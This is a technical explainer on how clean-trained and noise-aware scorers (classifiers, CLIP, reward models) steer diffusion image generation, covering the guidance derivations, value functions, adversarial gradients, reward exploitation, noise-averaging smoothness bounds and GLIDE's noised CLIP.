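# Noise-aware and noise-unaware scorers in diffusion guidance

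## How a scorer steers a diffusion model

A diffusion model is a neural network that turns random noise into an image by removing a little of the noise at a time, over tens or hundreds of steps. On its own, it produces images that resemble its training data. Users usually want something narrower, such as a picture that fits a sentence or one that human raters would like. One way to get this is guidance. A second network, called a scorer, takes an image and returns a number, and each step is nudged in the direction that raises that number. The scorer may be an image classifier, a network that rates how well a picture fits a caption, or a reward model fitted to human preferences. Most scorers are trained only on finished images, but guidance has to steer the image while it is still partly noise.

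### From noise to image

Training a diffusion model starts from the clean end. Take an image x_0 and mix it with Gaussian noise ε (an independent random number for every pixel value):

x_t = √ᾱ_t·x_0 + σ_t·ε, with σ_t = √(1 − ᾱ_t)

As the step number t goes from 0 to T, ᾱ_t falls from 1 to almost 0, so x_T is effectively pure noise. The network ε_θ(x_t, t) predicts the noise from the mixture x_t and the step number t. Its training loss is the squared error between the predicted and the true noise, averaged over images, steps and noise draws.

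Generation runs in the other direction. The sampler starts by drawing x_T at random. At each step, the noise prediction yields the mean μ and covariance Σ of a Gaussian distribution over slightly cleaner images, and the sampler draws x_{t−1} from it. This repeats until the sampler reaches x_0, and the images between x_T and x_0 are called noisy intermediates. A deterministic variant called DDIM adds no randomness after x_T and can use far fewer steps. Most current systems run the procedure on latents, which are compressed representations of images. Many are also flow models, which blend image and noise along a straight line and predict a velocity instead of the noise. The theory of guidance still applies to them, with different constants.

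The noise prediction has a second use. Divided by −σ_t, it approximates ∇ log p(x_t), the gradient of the log-density of noisy images at step t, which is to say the direction in which x_t would become a more typical noisy image. (Statisticians call this gradient the score function. It is unrelated to the score that a scorer returns, an unlucky clash of names.)

### Bayes' rule and the guidance scale

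Suppose the user wants an image of class y. The sampler then needs the score function of p(x_t | y) in place of that of p(x_t). By Bayes' rule, p(x_t | y) = p(x_t)·p(y | x_t) / p(y). Take logarithms and differentiate with respect to x_t; p(y) does not depend on x_t and drops out:

∇ log p(x_t | y) = ∇ log p(x_t) + ∇ log p(y | x_t)

The diffusion model already supplies the first term. The second is the gradient of a classifier's log-probability for y, where the classifier takes the noisy x_t as input rather than a clean image. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021), which made the method popular, therefore used noise-aware scorers, classifiers trained on images with the same noise as the diffusion model's training images.

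In the sampler the extra term becomes a shift of the mean. An unguided step draws from a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ. Multiply that Gaussian by the classifier's probability, replace the log-probability by a straight-line approximation around μ, and the result is a Gaussian with the same covariance and a new mean:

μ̂ = μ + s·Σ·∇ log p(y | x_t)

The derivation gives s = 1. It holds if the log-probability is nearly linear across the width of the Gaussian, which is a reasonable assumption when there are many small steps.

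The factor s is the guidance scale, and its justification is looser. Since s·∇ log p equals ∇ log pˢ, a scale above 1 amounts to following a sharpened classifier, one whose probabilities have been raised to the power s. Dhariwal and Nichol introduced it because they had to. With s = 1 and a diffusion model that had no class labels, their classifier gave the finished samples about a 50% probability of belonging to the intended class, and yet the samples did not look like that class. Larger scales brought the probability close to 100% and the pictures into line. Their results on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, at 256×256 pixels were:

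| Diffusion model | Guidance scale | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without class labels | none | 26.21 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Without class labels | 1 | 33.03 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Without class labels | 10 | 12.00 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| With class labels | none | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| With class labels | 1 | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| With class labels | 10 | 9.11 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) measures how far generated images are from real ones in a network's features, and lower is better. Precision is the share of generated images that fall among the real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall among the generated ones. A higher guidance scale raises precision but lowers recall, so individual images get better while the set becomes less varied. A user may well want this, so lost diversity alone doesn't mean the scorer is faulty.

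### CLIP and classifier-free guidance

A classifier has a fixed list of labels, so the usual scorer for free text has been CLIP, a pair of networks from 2021. An image encoder f and a caption encoder g each return a vector, and the dot product f(x)·g(c) is the score for image x and caption c. Contrastive training on batches of captioned images from a large dataset adjusts both encoders so that the dot product is high for true pairs and low for mismatched ones. Nobody rates the images, so a high score means only that the caption and image match each other better than they match the alternatives. CLIP guidance replaces the classifier's gradient with the gradient of this dot product. *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) trained a CLIP model on noisy images for this purpose, because the public CLIP models had been trained only on clean ones.

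Classifier-free guidance does without a separate scorer. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, had a practical complaint about classifier guidance (someone has to train an extra classifier on noisy data) and a more pointed one: following a classifier's gradient looks a good deal like an adversarial attack on the classifier. Their method trains one diffusion model and, for a random fraction of the examples, replaces the label or caption c with a blank. The same network can then predict the noise with c and without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

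ε̂ = ε_θ(x_t) + s·(ε_θ(x_t, c) − ε_θ(x_t))

If the conditional and unconditional predictions were both perfect, their difference would be proportional to the gradient of an implicit classifier, p(c | x_t) ∝ p(x_t | c) / p(x_t). With real networks, the difference is generally not the gradient of any classifier. Ho and Salimans consider this an advantage, because the guidance step can then hardly be a gradient attack on a classifier. The diffusion model can also handle noisy inputs, because it was trained only on them.

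Classifier-free guidance can't steer toward a property that never appeared as a label in training. A reward model's rating is computed from the image, so there is no caption to blank out. Scorers have therefore stayed in use, often on top of classifier-free guidance. *VaLoP* (Kim, 2026), for instance, starts from the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 with classifier-free guidance on and adds the gradient for a reward.

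### The exact target for a general reward

Let r(x_0) be any score for clean images. The standard aim is to sample from a tilted version of the diffusion model's distribution:

p_λ(x_0) ∝ p(x_0)·exp(λ·r(x_0))

Images with a high reward become more likely, but images to which the original model gives very low probability stay unlikely. The tutorial *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the same distribution as the one that maximizes expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. A larger λ makes the penalty weaker.

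The sampler works on noisy images, so it needs the noisy version of this distribution. Adding noise to it gives

p_λ(x_t) ∝ ∫ p(x_t | x_0)·p(x_0)·exp(λ·r(x_0)) dx_0 = p(x_t)·E[exp(λ·r(x_0)) | x_t]

where the expectation runs over all the clean images that could lie behind x_t, each weighted by its plausibility. After logarithms and a gradient, the correction to the diffusion model's score function is exactly ∇V_t(x_t), with

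V_t(x_t) = log E[exp(λ·r(x_0)) | x_t]

This is the value function. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) proved the result in this form in *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning* and pointed out that earlier methods for general rewards had all missed it. With r = log p(y | x_0) and λ = 1, V_t becomes log p(y | x_t), so the Bayes formula above is a special case. V_t equals λ·r at the clean end and is nearly flat at the noisy end, where x_t carries almost no information about x_0.

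By the same formula, scaling the classifier's gradient by s only approximates guidance toward the sharpened target. It follows the gradient of s·log E[p(y | x_0) | x_t], while the target requires the gradient of log E[p(y | x_0)ˢ | x_t]. The two agree only at s = 1 or once the noise is gone. *Energy-Weighted Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a toy example in which classifier-free guidance reproduces the intended distribution at scale 1 but drifts from it above 1, while guidance by the exact function continues to match it.

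Even a perfect scorer of clean images does not compute V_t. Suppose x_t is equally likely to have come from two pictures, one with reward 0 and one with reward 2, and λ = 1. Then V_t is log((1 + e²)/2), about 1.43. Calculating this requires both pictures, their probabilities and their rewards, but the scorer supplies only the rewards. In realistic cases, nobody can enumerate the possible pictures. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, cite proofs that exact sampling from the tilted distribution is NP-hard (no efficient general method is likely to exist) even for certain quadratic rewards. In practice, people therefore approximate, in three main ways.

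The crudest method is to feed x_t to the clean-trained scorer and use the resulting gradient. This requires nothing extra, but the scorer was not trained on noisy inputs like x_t, and there is no justification for treating r(x_t) as an estimate of V_t.

Another way is to train a scorer on noisy images. How closely it approximates the exact value function depends on the training loss. With unlimited data and capacity, a classifier trained in the ordinary way on noisy images converges to p(y | x_t), whose logarithm is the exact value function for that class. Lu and colleagues show the same for a contrastive loss, with CLIP training on noisy images as a special case. But a network that predicts a reward by least squares converges to the plain average E[r(x_0) | x_t], which in the example is 1 instead of the exact value, 1.43. This gap need not matter much, because *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion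 Alignment* (2026) derives that for small λ the plain average gives the right guidance to leading order, with λ absorbed into the guidance scale.

Another option is to keep a scorer trained on clean images and change its input. The diffusion model's noise prediction gives a one-step estimate of the finished image, called the predicted clean image, which the scorer can rate. This estimate is the average of all the clean images that could have produced x_t, so the method computes the reward of an average image, while the formula requires an average over rewards. In the example, the scorer would rate a blend of the two pictures, and the blend's reward can't be determined from their separate rewards.

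Kim compared two methods, using a scorer trained on noisy inputs and scoring the predicted clean image, and found that both go wrong at high noise. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, a guided step at high noise raised the reward less than half as much as one at low noise. This is a problem because the early, noisy steps determine the coarse structure of the image.

### Exploitation

Exploitation occurs when the optimized score rises while human judgement, or a score not used for steering, stays flat or falls. The definition needs this second measure because following a scorer's gradient tends to raise its score whether or not the images get better. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, plotted a clean-trained classifier's loss during guidance toward the class "indigo bird" and found that the loss could reach low levels in a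 failed run as well as in a successful one.

The method for measuring this comes from work on language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far one can optimize a learned reward before the true objective suffers. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its preferences. They then optimized text against the proxies, either by reinforcement learning or by drawing n answers and keeping the best one. The larger model's score first rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept climbing. For the best-of-n method, the larger model's score followed d·(α − β·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimized text has moved from the original model's.

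Image models show the pattern too. According to *GRPO-Guard* (2025), when people fine-tune diffusion and flow models on a reward, the reward typically tracks real quality only for a short period, after which further optimization can degrade the images. *When Optimization Meets Human Intent* (2026) lists heavy stylization, artifacts, and outputs that crowd around a few high-scoring patterns as the usual symptoms. However, an imperfect scorer does not always lead to a rise and then a fall in quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) observes that a scorer that is wrong by the same constant everywhere still ranks all images correctly. The effect depends on whether a scorer's errors favour the same outputs that optimization favours.

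Guidance can also overshoot because the value function is poorly approximated, even when the scorer has no flaw. Dandapanthula and Boffi studied a case without a neural scorer, using a Gaussian distribution and a reward that falls off with squared distance from a target point. They estimated the expectation in V_t from a single random clean sample, a common shortcut. By their formulas, when λ times the variance equals 1, exact guidance should move the mean two thirds of the way to the target and keep a third of the variance. The shortcut moves the mean slightly past the target and keeps about 14% of the variance. Using more samples improves the result very slowly.

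The held-out score needs to be chosen carefully. FID is computed from the features of an image classifier, and Ho and Salimans raised the possibility that classifier guidance improves FID partly because it is adversarial against classifiers of that kind. Even a sound score can be too coarse. *CriticHack* (2026), on robots trained with visual rewards, documents a case in which the task success rate rose while one specific failure became more common, so a check on task success alone would have missed the problem.

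## What a scorer trained on clean images does with noisy ones

Feeding x_t directly into a scorer trained on clean images can make guidance fail in two ways. The gradient may be uninformative, because the scorer can no longer identify what is in the picture and its gradient has no meaningful direction. Or the gradient may be adversarial, so that following it changes the image in ways that raise the score, often steeply, without altering the picture's content.

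Uninformative and adversarial gradients both lead to bad images, but they affect the final score differently. The scorer usually gives the finished image a low score after a run with uninformative gradients, so checking that score exposes the failure. After a run with adversarial gradients, the score is excellent and only a held-out score reveals the problem. The two problems also need different fixes, because giving the scorer an input it recognizes doesn't necessarily make its gradient less adversarial.

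### Uninformative gradients

*GradCheck* (Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues, 2024) uses a deliberately easy test, with 64×64-pixel images that each show one of four sports balls on a white background, at a random position, size and angle. The same small classifier, a MobileNet, was trained once on clean images and once on images with the diffusion model's noise, at steps drawn evenly from the whole schedule. (The paper calls the noise-aware version "robust", but doesn't mean resistant to attacks.) Both versions are right about 99% of the time on clean images. On noisy ones, the clean-trained classifier drops from 99.2% to 26.65%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four classes. The noise-aware classifier reaches 64.1%. The noisiest third of the images have no visible structure, so a classifier that guessed on those and got everything else right would reach 75%.

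The 26.65% is an average over all noise levels, including the nearly clean ones. If accuracy stayed at 99% up to some step and then fell to chance, that step would be only about 2% of the way into the schedule. The real decline is presumably more gradual, but the clean-trained classifier must be close to guessing for most of a sampling run.

Vaeth and colleagues then used both classifiers to steer a diffusion model toward baseballs. They rescaled each gradient to a standard length so that the two classifiers' gradients differed only in direction. At every step they computed the cosine similarity between the current gradient and the previous one, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The similarity was high and fairly steady with the noise-aware classifier, but close to zero for most of the run with the clean-trained classifier.

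Random directions would look much the same. An image of this size has 64×64×3 = 12,288 input values, and two random vectors with that many entries typically have a cosine of about 0.01 in magnitude. Pushes like these mostly cancel. A thousand equal pushes at right angles to each other move the image only about 32 times as far as a single push (the square root of 1,000), compared with 1,000 times as far if they all point in the same direction.

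The finished images support this. The clean-trained classifier labelled only 10 of the 64 images it had guided as baseballs, or 15.63%, which is no better than chance, and their FID was 126.5. With the noise-aware classifier, the figures were 96.88% and 26.6. An FID from 64 images is rough, and the comparison somewhat favours the noise-aware classifier because Vaeth and colleagues tuned the guidance scale on it. But the clean-trained classifier's guidance directions were nearly random, so a better scale would hardly have helped.

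Steadying the guidance direction alone does not help either. Vaeth and colleagues also passed the clean-trained classifier's gradients through Adam, an optimizer that averages gradients over successive steps and rescales them. The guidance became more consistent, but accuracy stayed at 15.63% and FID barely changed, at 127.5. The clean-trained classifier did better only when it rated the predicted clean image instead of x_t. Accuracy then rose to 39.06% without Adam and 85.94% with it.

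A year later, the same group moved on to photographs. In *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025) trained two MobileNetV3 classifiers on more than 160,000 celebrity faces from CelebA, again at 64×64 pixels. The classifiers predicted a single yes-or-no label, "female", which applies to 58.3% of the pictures. As before, they differed only in whether their training images contained the diffusion model's noise. The clean-trained classifier's accuracy on 20,000 validation images fell to the level of guessing less than a quarter of the way through the 400-step schedule.

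A quarter of the way through the noise schedule, x_100 still contains the photograph at 88% of its original contrast, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.48 (on the usual pixel scale from −1 to 1). The picture is grainy, but most people could still make out a face. The clean-trained classifier is at chance for the remaining three quarters of the schedule, including levels at which much of the picture is still recognizable.

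Guidance uses the classifier's gradient, though, and accuracy only indirectly says anything about that. Vaeth and colleagues therefore defined two measures of sensitivity. Take a clean image x_0 and a single draw of noise, and use that same draw to make both x_t and x_{t−1}. The two noisy images then differ very little: one has slightly more noise and slightly less picture. Let f be the classifier's logits, the raw outputs from which it computes probabilities. The logit sensitivity is

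S_l = ‖f(x_t) − f(x_{t−1})‖ / ‖x_t − x_{t−1}‖

and the gradient sensitivity is

S_g = ‖∇f(x_t) − ∇f(x_{t−1})‖ / ‖x_t − x_{t−1}‖

S_l is the change in output per unit of change in the image, roughly a first derivative along the path from clean to noisy. S_g is the same ratio for the gradient, so it resembles a second derivative, or curvature. When S_g is low, the guidance changes little from one step to the next, so features can enter the image gradually.

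Vaeth and colleagues found that the clean-trained classifier was far more sensitive than the noise-aware one on both measures, and they needed a logarithmic axis to plot the curves together. Scoring the predicted clean image lowered S_g substantially, though not to the noise-aware level. Using a moving average of the gradients closed much of the remaining gap.

S_g depends on the lengths of successive guidance vectors as well as their directions, although Vaeth and colleagues interpret it as a measure of whether the directions are similar. Multiplying all the logits by ten raises S_g tenfold without changing any direction. The cosine in *GradCheck* doesn't depend on length, so it is better evidence of whether directions are erratic.

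However, the length of the gradients also matters. In the CelebA experiments, Vaeth and colleagues did not rescale the gradients to a standard length, and the unaided clean-trained classifier pushed the sampler so far off course that it could not recover and produced no samples. In *GradCheck*, the sampler still produced images.

### Adversarial gradients

Both sensitivity measures follow the path from a clean image to a noisy one, and a random draw of noise largely sets the direction of that path. An adversarial gradient points in the worst direction, the one in which a small change to the image alters the score most. A scorer can therefore respond very little to random changes and still respond enormously to a change along its own gradient.

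A linear scorer shows this without other complicating factors. Let the score be w·x, where x has d = 12,288 inputs and each weight in w is drawn independently from a standard Gaussian. The gradient is w everywhere, so successive guidance steps have a cosine of exactly 1. S_g is therefore exactly 0, which means the gradients are as steady as possible by the standards of the previous experiments.

Now change every input by the same small amount ε, up or down. If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by ε·√d, or about 111·ε. If each sign matches the sign of its weight, every contribution is positive. The average absolute value of a standard Gaussian is √(2/π), about 0.80, so the score rises by ε·d·√(2/π), or about 9,800·ε. The ratio of the two is

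√(2d/π) ≈ 88

Both steps change each pixel value by the same amount, but one moves the score 88 times as far as the other. Guidance has an even stronger effect because it adds the gradient itself, not just its signs. A step along w moves the score √d ≈ 111 times as far as a random step of the same Euclidean length.

If ε is one grey level out of 256, or 2/255 on the scale from −1 to 1, the change is invisible, but the matched step raises the score by about 77, while the random step typically moves it by 0.9. If pixel values vary from image to image with a standard deviation of 0.5, the scores of different images have a standard deviation of about 55, so an invisible change can affect the score more than the ordinary difference between two images. The ratio between the effects of the matched and random steps grows with resolution, from 88 here to about 354 at 256×256 pixels.

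The argument comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). Researchers then usually blamed adversarial examples on the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that linear behaviour in a high-dimensional space is enough to cause them. The weights in the example above are random, so their gradient does not look like anything. But the paper also tested a linear classifier trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when every pixel was shifted by a quarter of the range from black to white, in the direction given by the sign of the gradient. This pattern of signs is the most damaging change of its size for that classifier, yet it did not look to people like it had anything to do with 3s or 7s.

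This is a problem for guidance because the gradient gives the correct direction for changing the score, but following it does not help draw a 7.

Real scorers are not linear, but they may be close enough. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from a formula for linear classifiers. Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to an image many times, and let μ be the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. The distance from the image to the nearest misclassified point is then

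−σ·Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, this comes to about 0.23. For a colour image of 32×32 pixels (3,072 inputs), a typical noise vector has length 5.54. The nearest error is therefore more than 20 times closer than the noise that exposed the 1%. Ford and colleagues searched for the nearest errors of several neural networks and found most of them at about the distance that the linear formula predicts.

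This means that a scorer that makes many errors in noise should also have nearby errors that a gradient can find, and training that lowers the error rate in noise should move those errors further away. In experiments by Ford and colleagues, training on Gaussian noise had both effects. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from deliberately attacked images, had less effect on errors in noise but moved the nearest errors even further away.

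### What averaging over noise does to a scorer

Shen and colleagues offer a more general reason why noise-aware scorers should give better gradients, based on the Lipschitz constant. The published version of their work calls the poor gradients "misaligned" instead of "adversarial". A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by any distance changes its output by at most L times that distance, so L caps the slope in every direction.

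Their proposition concerns any loss ℓ whose absolute value never exceeds C. Define a new function by averaging ℓ over Gaussian noise around the input:

ℓ̂(x) = E[ℓ(x + σ·ε)]

Then ℓ̂ has Lipschitz constant C·√(2/(πσ²)), or about 0.80·C/σ. The original ℓ may be as jagged as one likes, and may even jump.

The proof is short. Shen and colleagues adapt it from a lemma by Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. Write the average as an integral over all noisy points z:

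ℓ̂(x) = ∫ ℓ(z)·φ(z − x) dz

Here φ is the density of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Since x appears only inside φ, differentiating with respect to x never touches ℓ, and this is why ℓ need not be smooth. The slope of ℓ̂ along a unit vector u is

u·∇ℓ̂(x) = ∫ ℓ(z)·[u·(z − x)/σ²]·φ(z − x) dz

Replacing ℓ with its largest possible value C and the bracket with its absolute value shows that the slope is at most C/σ² times the average of |u·(z − x)|. Since u·(z − x) is the component of the noise along one direction, it is a one-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and its average absolute value is σ·√(2/π). The slope is therefore at most (C/σ)·√(2/π).

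For a loss with C = 1, such as one minus the probability of the target class, the cap on the slope is 0.80 at σ = 1, 1.6 at σ = 0.5 and 8 at σ = 0.1. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) derives a cap half as large, 1/(σ·√(2π)), for a function that stays between 0 and 1. The earlier change of one grey level in each of the 12,288 inputs has a Euclidean length of 0.87. With this smaller cap, it can shift the averaged probability by at most 0.35 at σ = 1 and 0.69 at σ = 0.5. At σ = 0.1 the limit is 3.5, which is no constraint because a probability can't change by more than 1. Without averaging there is no limit at any noise level, because a classifier with a hard threshold can jump from 0 to 1 over an arbitrarily short distance.

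The second half of the proposition caps how fast the gradient of ℓ̂ can change from place to place, which is the property that S_g probes. Shen and colleagues state the cap as 2C/σ, but the integral in their proof gives 2C/σ². The error makes little difference near σ = 1. At σ = 0.1, however, the correct cap is 200·C, not 20·C.

Guidance follows the gradient of a log-probability, which has no lower bound, so the assumption about C strictly fails for the most common scorer. A sharper form of the lemma avoids this problem. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks with guaranteed robustness, states that if p̂ is a probability averaged over noise, then Φ⁻¹(p̂) has Lipschitz constant 1/σ for any underlying network. The slope of log p̂ is therefore at most 0.80/σ where p̂ is one half and about 2.7/σ where p̂ is 0.01. The guidance can be steeper when the target class still looks unlikely,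 as it often does early in a run, but its slope is still bounded at any given p̂.

A more serious gap is that averaging over noise differs from training on it. The function ℓ̂ is an average over many noisy copies of the same input. Salman and colleagues compute this kind of average. Their classifier adds fresh noise to the image many times, runs the network on each copy and returns the most frequent answer. A noise-aware scorer in a diffusion sampler runs once, on x_t with no further noise added. Training on noise may well make the network smoother around noisy images, but the proposition doesn't show that it must. Shen and colleagues head the proposition "Time-dependent network is more robust and smooth", which is more than they prove.

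Whether training on noise is enough has to be settled by experiment, and the results from ordinary image classification conflict. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a network that misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits. When they trained it with random noise of the same size per pixel as the attack, the rate was still 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. Adversarial training cut it to 17.9%. They argue that random noise has, on average, no component along any given direction, so training seldom includes the changes that cause errors.

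Kindermans and Staats (2022) found a far larger effect in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, using an artificial visual task for which they could approximate unlimited training data. Restricting attacks to images that the task could produce removed 90% of the adversarial errors, and training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect. The remaining errors lay near the true class boundary and resembled ordinary mistakes on hard cases. The amount of training data may explain part of the disagreement with the digit experiment, but the tasks and attacks also differ. Neither experiment involved a diffusion model or a scorer trained across a schedule of noise levels.

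### A thousand gradient steps without a diffusion model

Shen and colleagues examined such scorers without a diffusion model, so whatever appeared in the picture came from the classifier's gradients. They started from an image with a random background and took 1,000 gradient steps toward one of two ImageNet classes, rooster or goldfinch.

The accumulated gradients from an off-the-shelf ResNet-50, a standard image classifier trained on clean photographs, showed no recognizable bird. Those from a noise-aware classifier visibly resembled the target, and those from a third, adversarially trained classifier were more vivid still. Training on noise thus seems to make gradients more readable, but less so than adversarial training does.

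The noise-aware classifier had one advantage over the ResNet-50, a second input for the noise level. Shen and colleagues lowered that input from its maximum toward zero over the 1,000 steps, as a sampler would, which may have helped the classifier form coarse shapes before details. But this input can't be the only thing that matters, because the adversarially trained classifier produced the clearest birds without one.

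Shen and colleagues also use the pictures to explain why guidance works when it does. If the gradient contains a faint bird, adding it to x_t gives the diffusion model something to sharpen in the following denoising steps. An unreadable pattern offers no such starting point, even if it raises the score just as much. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

They did measure the effect on guided images. Over 1,000 images per condition, they computed the classification loss for the target class with two networks, the ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one:

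| Images | Loss on the ordinary ResNet-50 | Loss on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Guided by the ordinary ResNet-50 | 5.91 | 6.17 |
| Guided by the adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 5.93 | 5.93 |
| Real photographs of the class | 5.91 | 5.93 |

The images that the ordinary network guided score as well as real photographs when that same network scores them, but clearly worse when the adversarially trained network does. The adversarially trained network guided the images in the second row, so the only held-out score there is the ordinary network's 5.93, which is close to the value for real photographs.

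Losses near 6 look strangely high for real photographs, but they would make sense if the code mistakenly computed the loss from probabilities instead of logits. The lowest possible loss with 1,000 classes would then be 5.91, and a loss of 6.17 would correspond to an average probability of about 0.74 for the target class, compared with 0.98 for real photographs. If so, the ordinary network's guidance usually did produce something like the right object, and the exploitation was moderate.

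In these guided runs, the ordinary ResNet-50 scored the predicted clean image rather than the raw x_t. Its gradients were still adversarial, so heavy noise in the input can't be the cause. Shen and colleagues narrowed the gap by averaging the gradient over randomly altered copies of the predicted image. They did not include a noise-aware classifier in this comparison, so their only evidence that such a classifier has less adversarial gradients is the bird pictures and a proposition about a different function.

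## GLIDE and the CLIP model trained on noisy images

A scorer that can't handle noisy images can be trained on them. Dhariwal and Nichol did this with a classifier for image classes in 2021, and at the end of that year GLIDE, a text-to-image system from OpenAI, extended the method to captions. GLIDE's noise-aware CLIP model guided image generation at least as well as a public CLIP model that needed several extra techniques. It also raised the automatic score for caption match more than classifier-free guidance did, but people preferred the images made with classifier-free guidance.

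### Why training on noise gives the right classifier

Dhariwal and Nichol built their classifier from the half of the diffusion network that shrinks an image to a coarse grid of features, and added a layer that pools these features into class scores. To make each training example, they took a photograph x_0 with label y, drew a random step t, and added the noise for that step to get x_t. The classifier receives x_t and t and returns a probability q(y | x_t) for every class. Its loss is −log q for the true label at every noise level.

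This may look unfair, since nobody can name a dog's breed through heavy noise. But many photographs could lie behind a given x_t, and their labels occur with probabilities p(y | x_t). The average loss at that x_t is therefore

−Σ_y p(y | x_t)·log q(y | x_t) = H + KL(p ‖ q)

H is the entropy of the true label probabilities, which the classifier can't change. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if q equals p. The best possible classifier thus returns p(y | x_t), the quantity the Bayes formula for guidance requires.

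Suppose a noisy image x_t has a 70% chance of coming from a photograph of a husky and a 30% chance of coming from one of a wolf. A classifier that assigns these classes probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61, while one that assigns 0.99 and 0.01 has an average loss of 1.39. Training on noisy images therefore pushes the classifier toward less confident predictions. A clean-trained classifier is never trained on such images, so its loss doesn't discourage confident predictions on them.

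However, the sampler has to normalize the classifier's raw outputs into probabilities and differentiate the logarithm of the target class's probability. Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024) note in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* that the loss fixes the raw outputs only up to a constant shared by all classes. This constant can vary from image to image, so the gradient of a single raw output may include a part unrelated to the class. Normalizing removes that part.

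The argument also assumes unlimited data. Training can add new noise to an image each time it is used, but it reuses the same photographs, and Dhariwal and Nichol randomly cropped their training images to reduce overfitting. They reported being able to raise the guidance scale tenfold "without obtaining adversarial examples". They based this on how the samples looked and on metrics such as FID, which is one of the metrics that Ho and Salimans suspected could be improved by attacking classifiers. At the end of their paper, Dhariwal and Nichol suggested guiding a diffusion model with a noisy version of CLIP.

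### The same argument for captions

CLIP has no list of classes, so its loss needs a different derivation. Write the score as

s(x, c) = κ·f(x)·g(c)

where the encoders' vectors f(x) and g(c) have length 1 and κ is a learned multiplier, around 100 in practice. A training batch contains N matching pairs of images and captions. The loss is the average of two multiple-choice problems: picking the right image for each caption, and picking the right caption for each image. In both, the probability of an option is proportional to exp(s).

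Consider the choice of an image for a given caption. As the batch grows, the wrong images become a fair sample of all images, and the score in effect defines a distribution over images:

q(x | c) = p(x)·exp(s(x, c)) / Z(c)

Z(c) is the average of exp(s(x′, c)) over random images x′, which makes the probabilities sum to 1. The loss is again a cross-entropy, so it is lowest when q(x | c) equals the true p(x | c). Solving for the score gives

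s(x, c) = log [p(x | c) / p(x)] + log Z(c)

Choosing a caption for a given image leads in the same way to

s(x, c) = log [p(c | x) / p(c)] + log Z′(x)

By Bayes' rule the two ratios are the same number, p(x, c) / (p(x)·p(c)). The leftover terms must then be equal for every image and caption. One of them depends only on the caption and the other only on the image, so both must be constant:

s(x, c) = log [p(c | x) / p(c)] + constant

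Uesaka and colleagues state this result for CLIP's two-sided loss. It also holds for finite batches, because *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), which introduced the one-sided loss, showed that the best score is proportional to the same ratio for any number of wrong options.

Now replace the clean images with noisy ones, and give the image encoder the step t. Nothing in the derivation changes, except that x_t takes the place of x. Since p(c) does not depend on the image,

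∇s(x_t, c) = ∇ log p(c | x_t)

This is the exact guidance term. A CLIP model trained on clean images has the same optimum with x_0 in place of x_t, so its gradient is correct only at the very end of sampling.

The two multiple-choice problems are not equally useful for guidance. Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator*, write out both ratios with their normalizers. Choosing an image for a caption leaves Z(c), which doesn't affect guidance because it has no gradient with respect to the image. Choosing a caption for an image leaves Z′(x), which can vary with the image. The formula for the one-sided loss in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) includes the same kind of term, an arbitrary function of the input that the model conditions on. A CLIP model trained only to choose captions for images could therefore rank captions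 perfectly and still have a gradient that pushes every image in some direction unrelated to the caption.

If a caption is 1,000 times more likely for a particular image than for images in general, the score is log 1,000 ≈ 6.9 above the constant. With κ = 100, that is a difference of only 0.069 in the dot product.

Real encoders may fall short of this optimum. Uesaka and colleagues note that training can get stuck because the optimization problem is not convex, and that a dot product of two short vectors may be unable to express the required ratios. The second obstacle is not fundamental, because Stuart and Wolf (2026) prove in *Expressivity In Multimodal Contrastive Learning* that two separate encoders can approximate any joint distribution of images and captions as closely as desired. However, their theorem assumes infinite data and shows only that suitable parameters exist, so training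 may still fail to find them.

### GLIDE's noise-aware CLIP model

GLIDE's main diffusion model has 3.5 billion parameters and generates 64×64-pixel images from captions. A second diffusion model, with 1.5 billion parameters, enlarges them to 256×256. Nichol and colleagues trained the noise-aware CLIP model, which they call "noised CLIP", for the 64×64 images because the guidance takes place at that resolution.

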